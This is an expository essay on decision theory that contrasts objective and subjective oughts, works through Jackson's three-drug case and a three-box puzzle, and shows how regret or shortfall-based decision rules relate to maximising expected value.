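# Caring about what is objectively best: the arguments, and how decision rules can model it under uncertainty

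## Objective value and expected value

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit her beliefs and desires. Its orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. This option may not be the one that would actually turn out best. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may, or must, care about which option would turn out best, and about how a decision rule could include that concern. The question matters most in moral decisions, where people often want to do what is really best.

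### The parts of a decision

A woman leaving for work has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her *options* are to carry it or leave it at home. A *state* is one complete way the facts outside her control might be. Only the weather matters here, so there are two states, one where it rains and one where it stays dry. An option and a state together determine an *outcome*, and each outcome has a number for how good it is. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3.

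| | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, define the *actual value* of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. An option has an actual value even if nobody chooses it. If the day stays dry, leaving the umbrella has an actual value of 10 and carrying it has an actual value of 8, so leaving it is the *objectively best option*.

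The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent who maximises expected value therefore carries it, even though she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that leaving it is objectively best. She carries it because leaving it would be 6 points worse if it rains, while carrying it would be only 2 points worse if it doesn't.

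Spencer and Wells also express expected value in terms of actual value. They multiply each number that an option's actual value might be by the agent's credence that it is that number, then add up the results. Expected value is then the agent's expectation of actual value. It need not be a value the option could actually have (no outcome in the table is worth 7.4). The probabilities can also be objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

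The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out two conventions for tables like this one. The states must not depend on the options, and the outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent. The textbook illustrates the second with two prisoners, who can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years. If only one does, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If both stay silent, each serves one. A prisoner who counts only her own years does better by confessing, whatever her partner does. If she wants the shortest combined term, she does better by staying silent, which makes the total eight years rather than ten if her partner confesses, and two rather than eight if her partner doesn't. The same convention applies to an agent who cares whether she picked the best available option. The table above gives a dry day with an umbrella a value of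 8, but if it bothers the woman that she could have had 10, that figure leaves out part of what she cares about.

### Two senses of "ought"

Suppose the day does stay dry. In one sense the woman ought to have left the umbrella at home, but in another she was right to carry it. The *objective ought* concerns what an agent should do given all the facts, "known and unknown" (Schwarz, *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*). The *subjective ought* concerns what she should do given her beliefs or evidence. *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (Sepielli 2012) gives a starker example, in which a pill will kill James but he reasonably believes it will cure him. He subjectively ought to take the pill, even though he objectively ought not to.

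Beliefs and evidence can diverge, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes a belief-relative ought from an evidence-relative one. Suppose the forecast supports a credence of 0.8 in rain, but wishful thinking leaves the woman at 0.1. Leaving the umbrella then has the higher expected value by her own credences (9 to 7.8), but carrying it has the higher expected value by her evidence (6.4 to 2). In most of the cases in this literature, the agents' credences match their evidence, so the two oughts agree.

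None of this requires consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of consequences matters to how one should act. Sepielli uses "value" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an act, wherever they come from. Schwarz, in *Does subjective uncertainty objectively matter?*, rejects consequentialism but still finds it plausible that an act is subjectively better to the extent that its expected objective value is greater. Schwarz is less sure whether an agent's uncertainty can lower an act's objective value. Suppose someone throws an empty bottle out of a window without looking, and it hits nobody. The act was subjectively wrong because it might have hurt someone, so counting the carelessness as an objective flaw as well seems to count the same risk twice. Schwarz thinks this objection is too quick, and gives the example of two patients who need the same liver, where tossing a coin may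 be objectively better than simply picking one because it is fairer.

Not everyone accepts that both oughts are genuine. In the National Football League's 2000 draft, teams chose 198 players before Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks in the game's history. Should the San Francisco 49ers have drafted Brady instead of Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played a regular-season game for them? Dividers, as Sepielli calls them in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, answer yes in one sense and no in another. Debaters think there is a single question and argue over its answer. For instance, Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, rejects the view that obligation is about maximising actual value and defends expected value instead. According to *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, the dispute can continue even if both sides admit that "ought" has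 several senses. Still, a Debater who rejects an objective ought can talk about the objectively best option, so most of the cases can be described in terms that both camps accept.

R. Eugene Bales drew a related distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, a method for working out what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarianism makes rightness depend only on actual consequences. A classic utilitarian can still decide by expected value or by rules of thumb. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, even though act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, give rules no place in the criterion of rightness.

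Expected value can play either role, though it sometimes fails as a procedure. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who calculates the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which of them scored 10. She has no time to recalculate, so she can't tell which door has the highest expected value, just as people usually can't tell which option has the highest actual value. Spencer and Wells conclude that she is rationally required to take the middle door, although the right-hand door has the highest expected value.

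### Three concerns under one name

"Caring about what is objectively best" can mean several things. One is caring which option has the highest actual value, but even this could mean wanting the best option or wanting as much value as possible. If an agent wants only the best option, it doesn't matter to her how much better or worse the others are, so she should pick the one most likely to be best. In Sepielli's example, option A has a 0.51 chance of a value of 100 and a 0.49 chance of a value of −1,000,000, and option B is certain to have a value of 99. A is more likely to be the best, but its expected value is −489,949, and surely the agent ought to choose B. Wanting as much value as possible can explain why, because it takes into account how much value each option might have.

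An agent may also care about what is really good, as opposed to what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that in orthodox decision theory, "value" means value according to the agent. A man who is indifferent to a stranger's pain can therefore maximise expected value in this sense by walking past her. Ralph Wedgwood points out that the general approach leaves open which kind of expected value a rational choice should maximise. One of its two main versions, which Wedgwood calls neo-Aristotelian, uses goodness. Goodness and value according to the agent coincide if the agent's preferences already follow the good.

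Finally, an agent may want to do what is right or best, whatever that turns out to be. This is *concern for rightness as such*. Schwarz's character Frederic, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, is a pure example, since his only basic desire is that whatever ought to be the case is the case. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) argues that rightness is the wrong thing to aim at. Suppose that you will later be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and that you have good evidence that you will wrongly help only a little. Then you learn that, through no fault of yours, both ways of helping may disappear. If they do, doing nothing will be permissible, and you will avoid acting wrongly. This would be welcome news if your ultimate aim were to avoid wrongdoing, but a conscientious person would think it bad news because she cares about the good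 she could have done. The argument does not count against the weaker claim that a person should want to find out what is right and act on it.

The first two cases below bear on the wish for the highest actual value. In Frank Jackson's case, a doctor must choose among three drugs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. Cases of uncertainty about morality itself then bring in the concerns for real goodness and for rightness as such.

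### Why maximise expected value?

Expected value is a fact about an agent's evidence. The woman with the umbrella wants a good day, and a high expected value isn't part of what makes a day good, so we need a reason for her to choose by expected value.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the simplest argument before more elaborate ones: an adequate rule should account for every possible outcome of an act and weight each in proportion to its probability. This excludes rules based only on the worst or most likely outcome. It will not persuade a cautious agent, who thinks bad outcomes deserve more than proportional weight.

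A more ambitious argument derives the numbers from the agent's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, then Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if her preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions of coherence, there are numbers (*utilities*) such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. On this account, utilities represent her consistent preferences rather than an extra quantity she is pursuing.

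The theorem is less helpful when the numbers instead measure something such as lives saved or total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a utilitarian's utilities could be any increasing function of total welfare, so doubling the welfare need not double the utility. She can therefore be coherent without maximising expected welfare.

Sepielli's own answer is that what I subjectively ought to do is "the best try for me at doing what's objectively valuable". Putting everything into penny stocks offers an investor the highest possible return, but it isn't her best try at making money. She still wants money, and she needs no notion of "subjective money" to invest sensibly. Sepielli also observes that someone who thinks "it's probably going to rain, so I ought to take an umbrella" is thinking about the weather, not about her own mind. On this view, an uncertain agent aims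 at actual value and uses expected value to pursue it. This seems to me common sense, and it answers the puzzle about motive, but it leaves open which function of values and probabilities identifies the best try.

It is harder to settle whether there is anything further to care about. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, and working out what she subjectively ought to do properly settles her deliberation. On this view, there is nothing further for her to care about. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer describe and reject an opposing intuition that the objective ought is more authoritative because it is the guide we would follow if we knew more, while the subjective ought is a fallback. Someone who has this intuition may care how her option compares,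 in the actual state, with the others she could have taken.

### Dominance

Two principles for comparing options make this last worry more precise. One option *statewise dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state. Suppose the woman has a second umbrella that is heavier and no better in the rain. Taking the heavy umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while taking the light one is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. The light umbrella statewise dominates the heavy one, so she can know that it has the higher actual value without knowing anything about the weather.

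The reasoning goes wrong if her choice affects which state obtains. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who threatens to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off not having paid. But paying keeps it whole, and a new one costs $1,000, so she should pay.

*Stochastic dominance* compares *prospects*, which are options described only by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red or blue. One ticket pays 10 on red and 0 on blue, and another pays 1 on red and 11 on blue. The second ticket is certain to pay at least 1, has the same even chance of paying at least 10, and is the only one that can pay 11.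 It therefore stochastically dominates the first, but it does not statewise dominate it, because it pays less on red. Statewise dominance does imply stochastic dominance, as long as the states are independent of the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists *stochasticism* among the axioms that support expected utility theory. This axiom says that which options are permissible depends only on their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, so it makes no difference which outcome occurs in which state. But it might make a difference to an agent who cares about having the best option. Suppose a ball is drawn that is equally likely to be red, white or blue. Ticket X pays 1, 2 and 3 on those colours, and ticket Y pays 2, 3 and 0. X stochastically dominates Y because both tickets have the same chances of paying 2 and 3, but X's remaining payoff is 1 and Y's is 0.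 Yet Y is the better ticket on red and white. An agent who maximises expected value takes X, while one who wants only to end up with the better ticket has a two-in-three chance of doing so if she takes Y.

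## The doctor with three drugs

In a 1991 article, Frank Jackson described a doctor who does the sensible thing while knowing that something else would be better. The doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980, and philosophers also use a version about miners trapped in one of two shafts.

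The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a complete cure a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, and assumes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| | B cures, C kills (credence 0.5) | C cures, B kills (credence 0.5) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe A, and this doesn't depend on the exact odds. If the probability that B is the cure is *p*, B has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 90 only when *p* is above 0.95. Yet in each state one of the other drugs is worth 10 more than A, so Jill can be certain before she prescribes A that it is not the objectively best option.

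### The option most likely to be best

Suppose Jill follows the rule "do whatever is most likely to be objectively best". B and C each have a 0.5 chance of being best and A has none, so she must pick B or C and accept an even chance of killing John. Sepielli's example of the certain 99 already counted against this rule, but the sensible option there had a 0.49 chance of being best, whereas A has no chance.

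Jill subjectively ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that she objectively ought not to. This conflicts even with a much weaker principle that seems safe, that if you are certain you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it. Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, finds a related assumption in much of the literature, that a person subjectively ought to do whatever she would objectively be required to do if her beliefs were true. Jill's beliefs are true, so this assumption wrongly implies that her two obligations coincide. Dorsey proposes instead that subjective obligations come from the balance of subjective reasons, just as objective obligations come from the balance of objective ones. On this account, the reason not to risk John's life can count towards what Jill subjectively ought to do.

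The rule would make sense in some activities. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, imagines a tennis player with three strategies. One will win her a lot of points but not the match. Of the other two, one will win the match easily and the other will lose it badly, and she doesn't know which is which. She should gamble, because only winning counts. Mason calls the moral view that works like this "bestness fetishism". On this view, a partial cure is worth nothing if a full cure was possible. Consequentialists value goodness, and a partial cure does plenty of good, though they sometimes sound like bestness fetishists when they say "do what is best".

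So a decision rule that models a concern for the best has to account for how far an option falls short in the states where it isn't best, as regret-based rules do, and not just count the states where it is best.

### An "ought" that depends on evidence

Jackson argues that a conscientious doctor picks A because what she morally ought to do depends on her own view of the situation. As Mason explains, Jackson combines the values Jill ought to have with the beliefs she actually has. A moral theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent", and the fact that B would cure John is not part of Jill's story. Telling her to prescribe the curative drug is useless if she can't identify it.

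This is the argument from guidance, and it proves less than it first seems to. Mason points out that if a standard is stricter than the agent's own opinion, she will sometimes be unable to follow it. An unreasonable doctor, for example, can't follow the instruction to do what a reasonable doctor would do with the same evidence. If the standard is her own opinion, the instruction becomes "do what you think is right", which doesn't help a doctor who has no idea what to think.

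An objective theory can also guide people indirectly. In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) pairs an objective criterion of rightness with decision guides for people who can't work out what it requires, such as "maximise expected value" or even "do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances". An agent applies the objective theory indirectly if she uses one of these guides because she believes it suits the theory. A utilitarian doctor who gives A because she is following such a guide is trying to follow utilitarianism, even though she knows that A won't maximise welfare.

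Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, tries to defend the argument with a more modest premise. The premise is only that a normative theory can *sometimes* guide someone correctly, so that she does what the theory requires because she correctly recognises that the theory requires it. Fox argues that this can never happen if what we ought to do depends on all the facts. Fox assumes that anyone who takes this view of action must also accept that what we ought to believe depends on all the facts. One of Fox's reasons is that "ought" seems to express the same kind of overall assessment in both domains. Still, this assumption is the obvious one to challenge, since evidence seems to bear on what we ought to believe in a way that it may not bear on what we ought to do.

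Michael Zimmerman argues for an evidence-based "ought" in a different way, which Smith (2011) sets out in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong. Jill is conscientious, and she prescribes A. If acting rightly meant choosing the objectively best option, she would know that prescribing A was wrong. So acting rightly must mean something else, and Zimmerman proposes that it means choosing the option with the highest expected value on her evidence.

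Smith has two objections. Suppose Jill has been reading moral philosophy and thinks there is a 0.9998 chance that only the objectively best option is right. She should still prescribe A, although she now thinks it almost certainly wrong, and she should do the same if the chance is 0.99998. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk acting wrongly, so it is hard to see why Jill may prescribe A when she puts the probability at 0.99998 but not when she puts it at 1.

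The other objection applies Zimmerman's argument to his own view. Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a tremor. At worst, she could lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he gives her one treatment, and her right hand if he gives her another. Smith values these outcomes at −30, −110 and −160. Harry has no idea how likely any of them is, but a reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Like the firefighter who lost her card, he knows that the cautious option fails the test but doesn't know which option passes it. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing rather than risk Renee's hands. By Zimmerman's reasoning, maximising expected value then can't be what makes an act right either, and the right act is the one with the least bad worst outcome. But there could also be cases where a doctor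 can't identify that act, and so on. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty and can't establish any account of obligation.

Zimmerman could reply that the colleague is saying what is best on the colleague's evidence, which doesn't change Harry's own obligation. Mason accepts this reply for theories that use the agent's actual beliefs. But it fails if the standard is what a *reasonable* doctor would believe. Suppose Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which drug kills. She then knows that A is not the best option by that standard, but she still shouldn't guess. So the argument from conscientiousness seems to fail, at least for versions of the view that demand reasonable beliefs.

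Its conclusion might still be true, and Mason defends it on other grounds. If an act is right because of the goodness it produces, an agent who is unsure how much goodness each act will produce can compromise, because a somewhat less good outcome still has something in its favour. An absolutist about killing can't compromise in this way. Imagine three buttons. The first will kill one person. Of the other two, one will kill a thousand people and the other nobody, but you don't know which is which. The absolutist's only instruction is "Kill no one", which gives no guidance here. Mason compares it to a sponge cake recipe, which may cover what to do if you have no white sugar but not what to do if you have no eggs.

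Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, offers a different kind of evidence, drawn from how people talk. Suppose Jill prescribes A and later learns that B was the cure. She might well say "I should have prescribed B", but she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. Spelman infers that "should" has an objective sense and "moral obligation" doesn't. The difference in usage is real, but perhaps it has another explanation. Saying that someone violated an obligation usually suggests that she is to blame, and nobody blames Jill for prescribing A. We would blame her if she had prescribed B, even though it would have cured the patient.

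### Expected value as a way of aiming at value

A different explanation keeps objective value as the basic standard and treats expected value as the way to pursue it. Oddie and Menzies's *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value* (1992) argues, in a passage Mason quotes, that failures to achieve the ideal come in degrees, so "a miss is not always as bad as a mile". The partial cure misses the ideal by 10, while John's death misses it by 200. An agent who cares about objective value therefore has a reason to give A, without needing a separate kind of value that exists only relative to her evidence. This is close to Sepielli's idea that the subjectively right act is the agent's best try at what is objectively valuable.

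Mason disputes a similar claim by Julia Driver, who holds that what Jill ought to do given her evidence depends in some way on what is objectively best. Mason replies that prescribing A is not a way of doing what is best, or of getting as close to it as possible. That is right if "what is best" means giving the curative drug, since prescribing A abandons any chance of that. But the reply doesn't count against the view that Jill is aiming at John's health. She can aim for as much of it as possible and settle for 90 because trying for 100 is too dangerous. On this reading, goodness is basic, and the fact that a particular option is *best* has no special role.

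The explanation is attractive, but it leaves out two things. The first is which probabilities to use. If John's body chemistry already settles that B will cure him, the objective chance that B will cure him is 1, so an expected value calculated from objective chances would favour B. Expected value favours A only if it is calculated from Jill's credences or from the probabilities that her evidence supports.

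Jackson's case refutes the rule of picking the option most likely to be best, but it is compatible with many other rules, so it doesn't show that we should weigh outcomes exactly in proportion to their probabilities. On the encyclopedia's figures, a doctor who maximises expected value prescribes A, but so does a cautious doctor who always picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, since A's worst outcome is worth 90. The two rules give different answers if we suppose that the dangerous drug would leave John with a relief worth 85 instead of killing him. B and C then each have an expected value of 92.5, so the doctor who maximises expected value gambles on one of them, while the cautious doctor still prescribes A. Mason allows that caution may sometimes be the more appropriate policy, for example when the risk falls disproportionately on one person.

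### Small wrongs and grave ones

Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends the view that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts of the situation and not on the agent's beliefs or evidence. On this view, prescribing A is wrong, but Graham agrees that a conscientious doctor would prescribe it, and so has to reject Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people. In *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues that a conscientious person cares more about avoiding an act the more wrong it is. Jill therefore accepts the certainty of a minor wrong, leaving John partly cured, to avoid the risk of a grave one, killing him.

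In an earlier article, Graham said that the "ought" in "Jill ought to prescribe A" is pragmatic. It concerns how she should pursue her goals given what she believes. The devil could use "ought" in the same sense when he concludes that he ought to send a plague rather than an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering. On this view, the word sounds moral in Jill's case only because her goals are moral.

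Smith objects that this brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. Graham refuses to accept both an objective and a subjective moral "ought" because an agent can't decide what to do when the two conflict. But there are also objective and subjective pragmatic oughts, and they conflict in the same way. The account also makes Jill's obligation depend on her goals. Even if she cared nothing for morality, we would say that she morally ought to prescribe A rather than risk John's life. Graham later revised the account so that the relevant goals are the ones Jill ideally *should* have, those of a morally conscientious person. Smith replies that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and that an "ought" tied to the moral ideal is simply a moral "ought". I think this criticism succeeds, but it doesn't undermine the idea that wrongs come in degrees, which is the main explanation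 of Jill's choice.

Mason asks whether that idea differs from what Graham's opponents say. Suppose we measure how wrong an option is by how far it falls short of the best. Prescribing A is then certain to be wrong to degree 10. Prescribing B has an even chance of being wrong to degree 200 and otherwise isn't wrong, which averages 100. A's average is 90 lower, and this equals its lead in expected value. If degrees of wrongness are quantities like these, Mason argues, they work just as degrees of badness do, and Graham's view differs only in its terminology. If they only rank options from less to more wrong, Jill can't tell whether a risk of the graver wrong is worth taking.

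Another question is whether wrongness is what a conscientious person minds. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, someone who wanted above all to avoid acting wrongly could do so by becoming irreversibly incompetent, since morality requires very little of people who can do very little. One might answer that making yourself incompetent would itself be wrong, but that answer doesn't apply to the example in which options disappear through no fault of yours. The post suggests that the concern Graham describes should be about how worthwhile each option is, which makes the explanation of Jill's choice much the same as Oddie and Menzies's.

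### Asking a colleague

Suppose a colleague who knows that B is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to prescribe B". This seems true, although Jill's evidence favours A. Defenders of an objective "ought" rely heavily on examples like this. In one of Graham's examples, which Mason discusses, I have promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all my evidence indicates that it isn't. If you know the time and tell me that I am obliged to turn on the light, what you say seems true, so my obligation seems to depend on the time rather than on my evidence about it.

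Zimmerman responds that the advice is strictly false, though the adviser may be morally obliged to give it. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that "You should prescribe B" is short for a remark about where the adviser's evidence points. Jill would ask her colleague what the evidence was, rather than simply obey or reply that the remark was false given her own evidence. Spelman adds that Jill wants medical information from another doctor. She already knows what morality requires of her given the information she has. People who want moral advice tend to go to an impartial friend, a religious authority or an ethicist.

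Advisers who know more than Jill, but not everything, are a problem for the objective reading. Schroeder (2018), in *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*, describes the common view that advice uses the objective "ought", and challenges it with a puzzle about four envelopes. We can build a similar case by adding a fourth drug to Jackson's. On Jill's evidence, drug D is equally likely to be worth 96 or −100, so its expected value is −2. Her colleague has learnt that D is worth 96 but, like Jill, doesn't know whether B or C is best. The colleague will naturally say "You ought to prescribe D". Yet Jill's own evidence favours A, and the objectively best option is B or C. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* concludes that our practice of giving advice supports an "ought" that depends on what a partly informed adviser knows just as much as one that depends on all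 the facts.

Jill's wish to ask is more revealing than the wording of the answer. In the three-drug case, suppose the colleague is certain to identify the cure. Whichever drug it is, Jill can then expect an outcome worth 100 instead of 90, so it is worth giving up as much as 10 for the answer, perhaps by accepting a delay that prolongs John's discomfort. A good doctor would also hope that the colleague is at work today. That hope would be puzzling if she only wanted to choose the option with the highest expected value on her evidence, because she can do that whether or not the colleague is there, by asking him if he is and prescribing A if he isn't. Her hope makes sense because she wants John to get better.

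None of this requires caring which option is *best*, beyond caring how much good each option would do. Suppose the colleague is unreliable and identifies the cure correctly only nine times in ten. The drug he names has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80, which is less than A's 90, so Jill should prescribe A whatever he says and should give up nothing to hear him. Someone who wanted above all to give the best drug would be eager to ask, because following his advice would give her a 0.9 chance of doing so.

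Jill could have some concern of this kind and still prescribe A. Suppose she counts failing to give the best drug as a loss of 2, on top of whatever happens to John. A is then worth 88 to her, and B and C are worth −1 each. She would gamble on B or C only if the added loss were more than 180. So we can't tell from her prescription whether she has the concern, but we can tell from how much she will give up for reliable advice. With an added loss of 2, she will give up as much as 12. If getting the advice means a delay that leaves John 11 worse off, she will accept the delay and then cure him. He ends up with 89, which is less than the 90 he would have had if she had given him A straight away.

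## Three boxes: scoring a choice by its shortfall from the best

The extra loss of 2 that we gave Jill for failing to give the best drug was arbitrary and ignored how far she fell short. A more general way to model a concern for the best is to penalise each option according to how far it falls short of the best one. A simple case from Spencer's (2019) *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* can show how this works. An agent must take exactly one of three closed boxes. She knows that the middle box holds $9 and that one of the other two holds $10 and the other nothing, but she doesn't know which. In fact the $10 is in the right-hand box, so she objectively ought to take that one, although she subjectively ought to take the middle one. The case has the same structure as the drug case.

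An option's *shortfall* in a state is the value of the best option available in that state minus the option's own value. If each dollar has a value of 1, the boxes compare as follows, with shortfalls in brackets.

| | Left holds 10 (credence 0.5) | Right holds 10 (credence 0.5) | Expected value | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left box | 10 (0) | 0 (10) | 5 | 5 |
| Middle box | 9 (1) | 9 (1) | 9 | 1 |
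| Right box | 0 (10) | 10 (0) | 5 | 5 |

Let *f* be a function that turns a shortfall into a penalty and never gives a larger shortfall a smaller penalty. The agent works out each option's penalty in each state, averages these penalties weighted by her credences in the states, and chooses the option with the lowest average. Varying *f* gives a family of rules.

### Why a straight line adds nothing

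The simplest *f* leaves the shortfall as it is. The middle box then has an average penalty of 1 and the others have 5, so the middle box wins by 4. That is exactly its lead in expected value, and the match is no accident. Write *V*(*a*, *s*) for the value of option *a* in state *s*, *M*(*s*) for the value of the best option in that state, and *p*(*s*) for the agent's credence in it. Then:

expected shortfall of *a* = Σ *p*(*s*)[*M*(*s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*)*M*(*s*) − Σ *p*(*s*)*V*(*a*, *s*)

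The first sum on the right is the value the agent could expect if she always picked the best option. It is the same for every option (10, for the boxes). The second sum is the expected value of *a*. Ranking options from lowest to highest expected shortfall therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected value. Multiplying every penalty by a positive number, or adding a fixed amount to all of them, doesn't change the order, so the result holds for any *f* whose graph is a rising straight line. The result assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on which option the agent chooses.

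The converse also holds. Suppose *f* always ranks options as expected value does. Take two equally likely states, with a best option worth the same in both. An option with shortfalls of 2 and 6 has the same expected value as one with a shortfall of 4 in each state, so *f*(4) must be halfway between *f*(2) and *f*(6). The same reasoning applies to every other pair of shortfalls, and the only rising functions that always meet this condition are straight lines.

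So an agent who wants to get as close to the best as she can, on average, behaves exactly like someone who only maximises expected value. This is also why measuring the wrongness of Jill's options by their distance from the best led to the same prescription, by the same margin, as expected value. A concern for the best can change what an agent chooses only if *f* isn't a straight line.

### Minding any miss, or minding big ones

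The most extreme case is a step function, which gives no penalty for a shortfall of 0 and a penalty of 1 for any other. An option's average penalty is then the probability that it isn't the best, so the agent takes the option most likely to be best. The middle box is certainly not the best, so its average penalty is 1, while the other two boxes average 0.5 each. She gambles on one of those two, as Jill would have under the same rule.

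A less crude option is a power of the shortfall, *f*(*r*) = *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. The middle box then scores 1 whatever *k* is, because its shortfall is always 1. Each of the other boxes has an even chance of a shortfall of 10, so it scores 0.5 × 10<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 50 when *k* is 2, 5 when *k* is 1, about 1.58 when *k* is 0.5 and about 0.79 when *k* is 0.2. The agent's preference changes where 10<sup>*k*</sup> = 2, at *k* = log<sub>10</sub>(2), or about 0.30. Below that point she counts losing $10 as less than twice as bad as losing $1, so she prefers an even chance of losing $10 to a certain loss of $1.

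As *k* falls towards 0, the power rule approaches the step function, and the agent cares more about whether it misses the best than by how much. When *k* is above 1, large shortfalls count disproportionately, so the agent favours the middle box more than an expected value maximiser would. People might describe either attitude as caring about what is objectively best, but the two have opposite effects on the appeal of the middle box.

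A third kind of *f* suits someone who cares partly, but not only, about what is best. It adds a fixed amount *c* to any shortfall above zero, as we did for Jill with *c* at 2. The middle box then scores 1 + *c* and the others score 5 + *c*/2, so the agent gambles only if *c* is more than 8. Wilkinson (2024), in *Regret Aversion*, suggests that a partial concern of this sort is what makes *regret aversion* attractive, especially in moral decisions. Regret aversion is roughly a preference for one's chosen option to turn out better than its alternatives would have, or perhaps a lot better. To model the "a lot better" version, we could penalise only shortfalls above some threshold. With the threshold at $2, the middle box never incurs a penalty.

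### Minimax regret and regret theory

Decision theorists have long used shortfalls, which they call regret. Leonard Savage's rule of *minimax regret* (1951), meant for agents who have no probabilities, selects the option whose largest shortfall in any state is smallest. The largest shortfall is 1 for the middle box and 10 for the others, so the rule selects the middle box. It is the opposite extreme from the step function, because as *k* rises the largest possible shortfall comes to outweigh everything else. Minimax regret is a poor rule for an agent who does have probabilities. If she learns that the left box is 99.9 per cent likely to hold the $10, its expected value is 9.99, but the largest shortfalls don't change, so the rule still selects the middle box.

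Two theories published in 1982 reintroduced probabilities. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, David Bell observes that people often violate expected utility theory when they choose between monetary gambles. He suggests that money may not fully describe what they get. People may feel a sense of loss when they learn that another option would have paid more, and may reasonably give up some financial return to avoid that feeling.

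*Regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1982) develops a similar idea for choices between two options. The agent's satisfaction with an outcome is the outcome's ordinary value plus a term that depends on how that value compares with what the other option would have given her. The term is negative if she did worse (regret) and positive if she did better (rejoicing). If the term is proportional to the difference in value, the theory reduces to maximising expected value, much as the linear shortfall rule does. Loomes and Sugden instead assume that doubling the difference more than doubles the size of the term.

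This assumption can explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1,000. Its expected profit is zero. If we square the shortfalls, not buying the ticket scores 0.001 × 999², or about 998, while buying it scores just under 1, so she buys it. Now suppose she can pay $1 to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000. Going uninsured has the same shortfalls as not buying the ticket, and insuring has the same shortfalls as buying it, so she buys the insurance too. An expected utility maximiser who is consistently cautious about money would buy the insurance but not the ticket.

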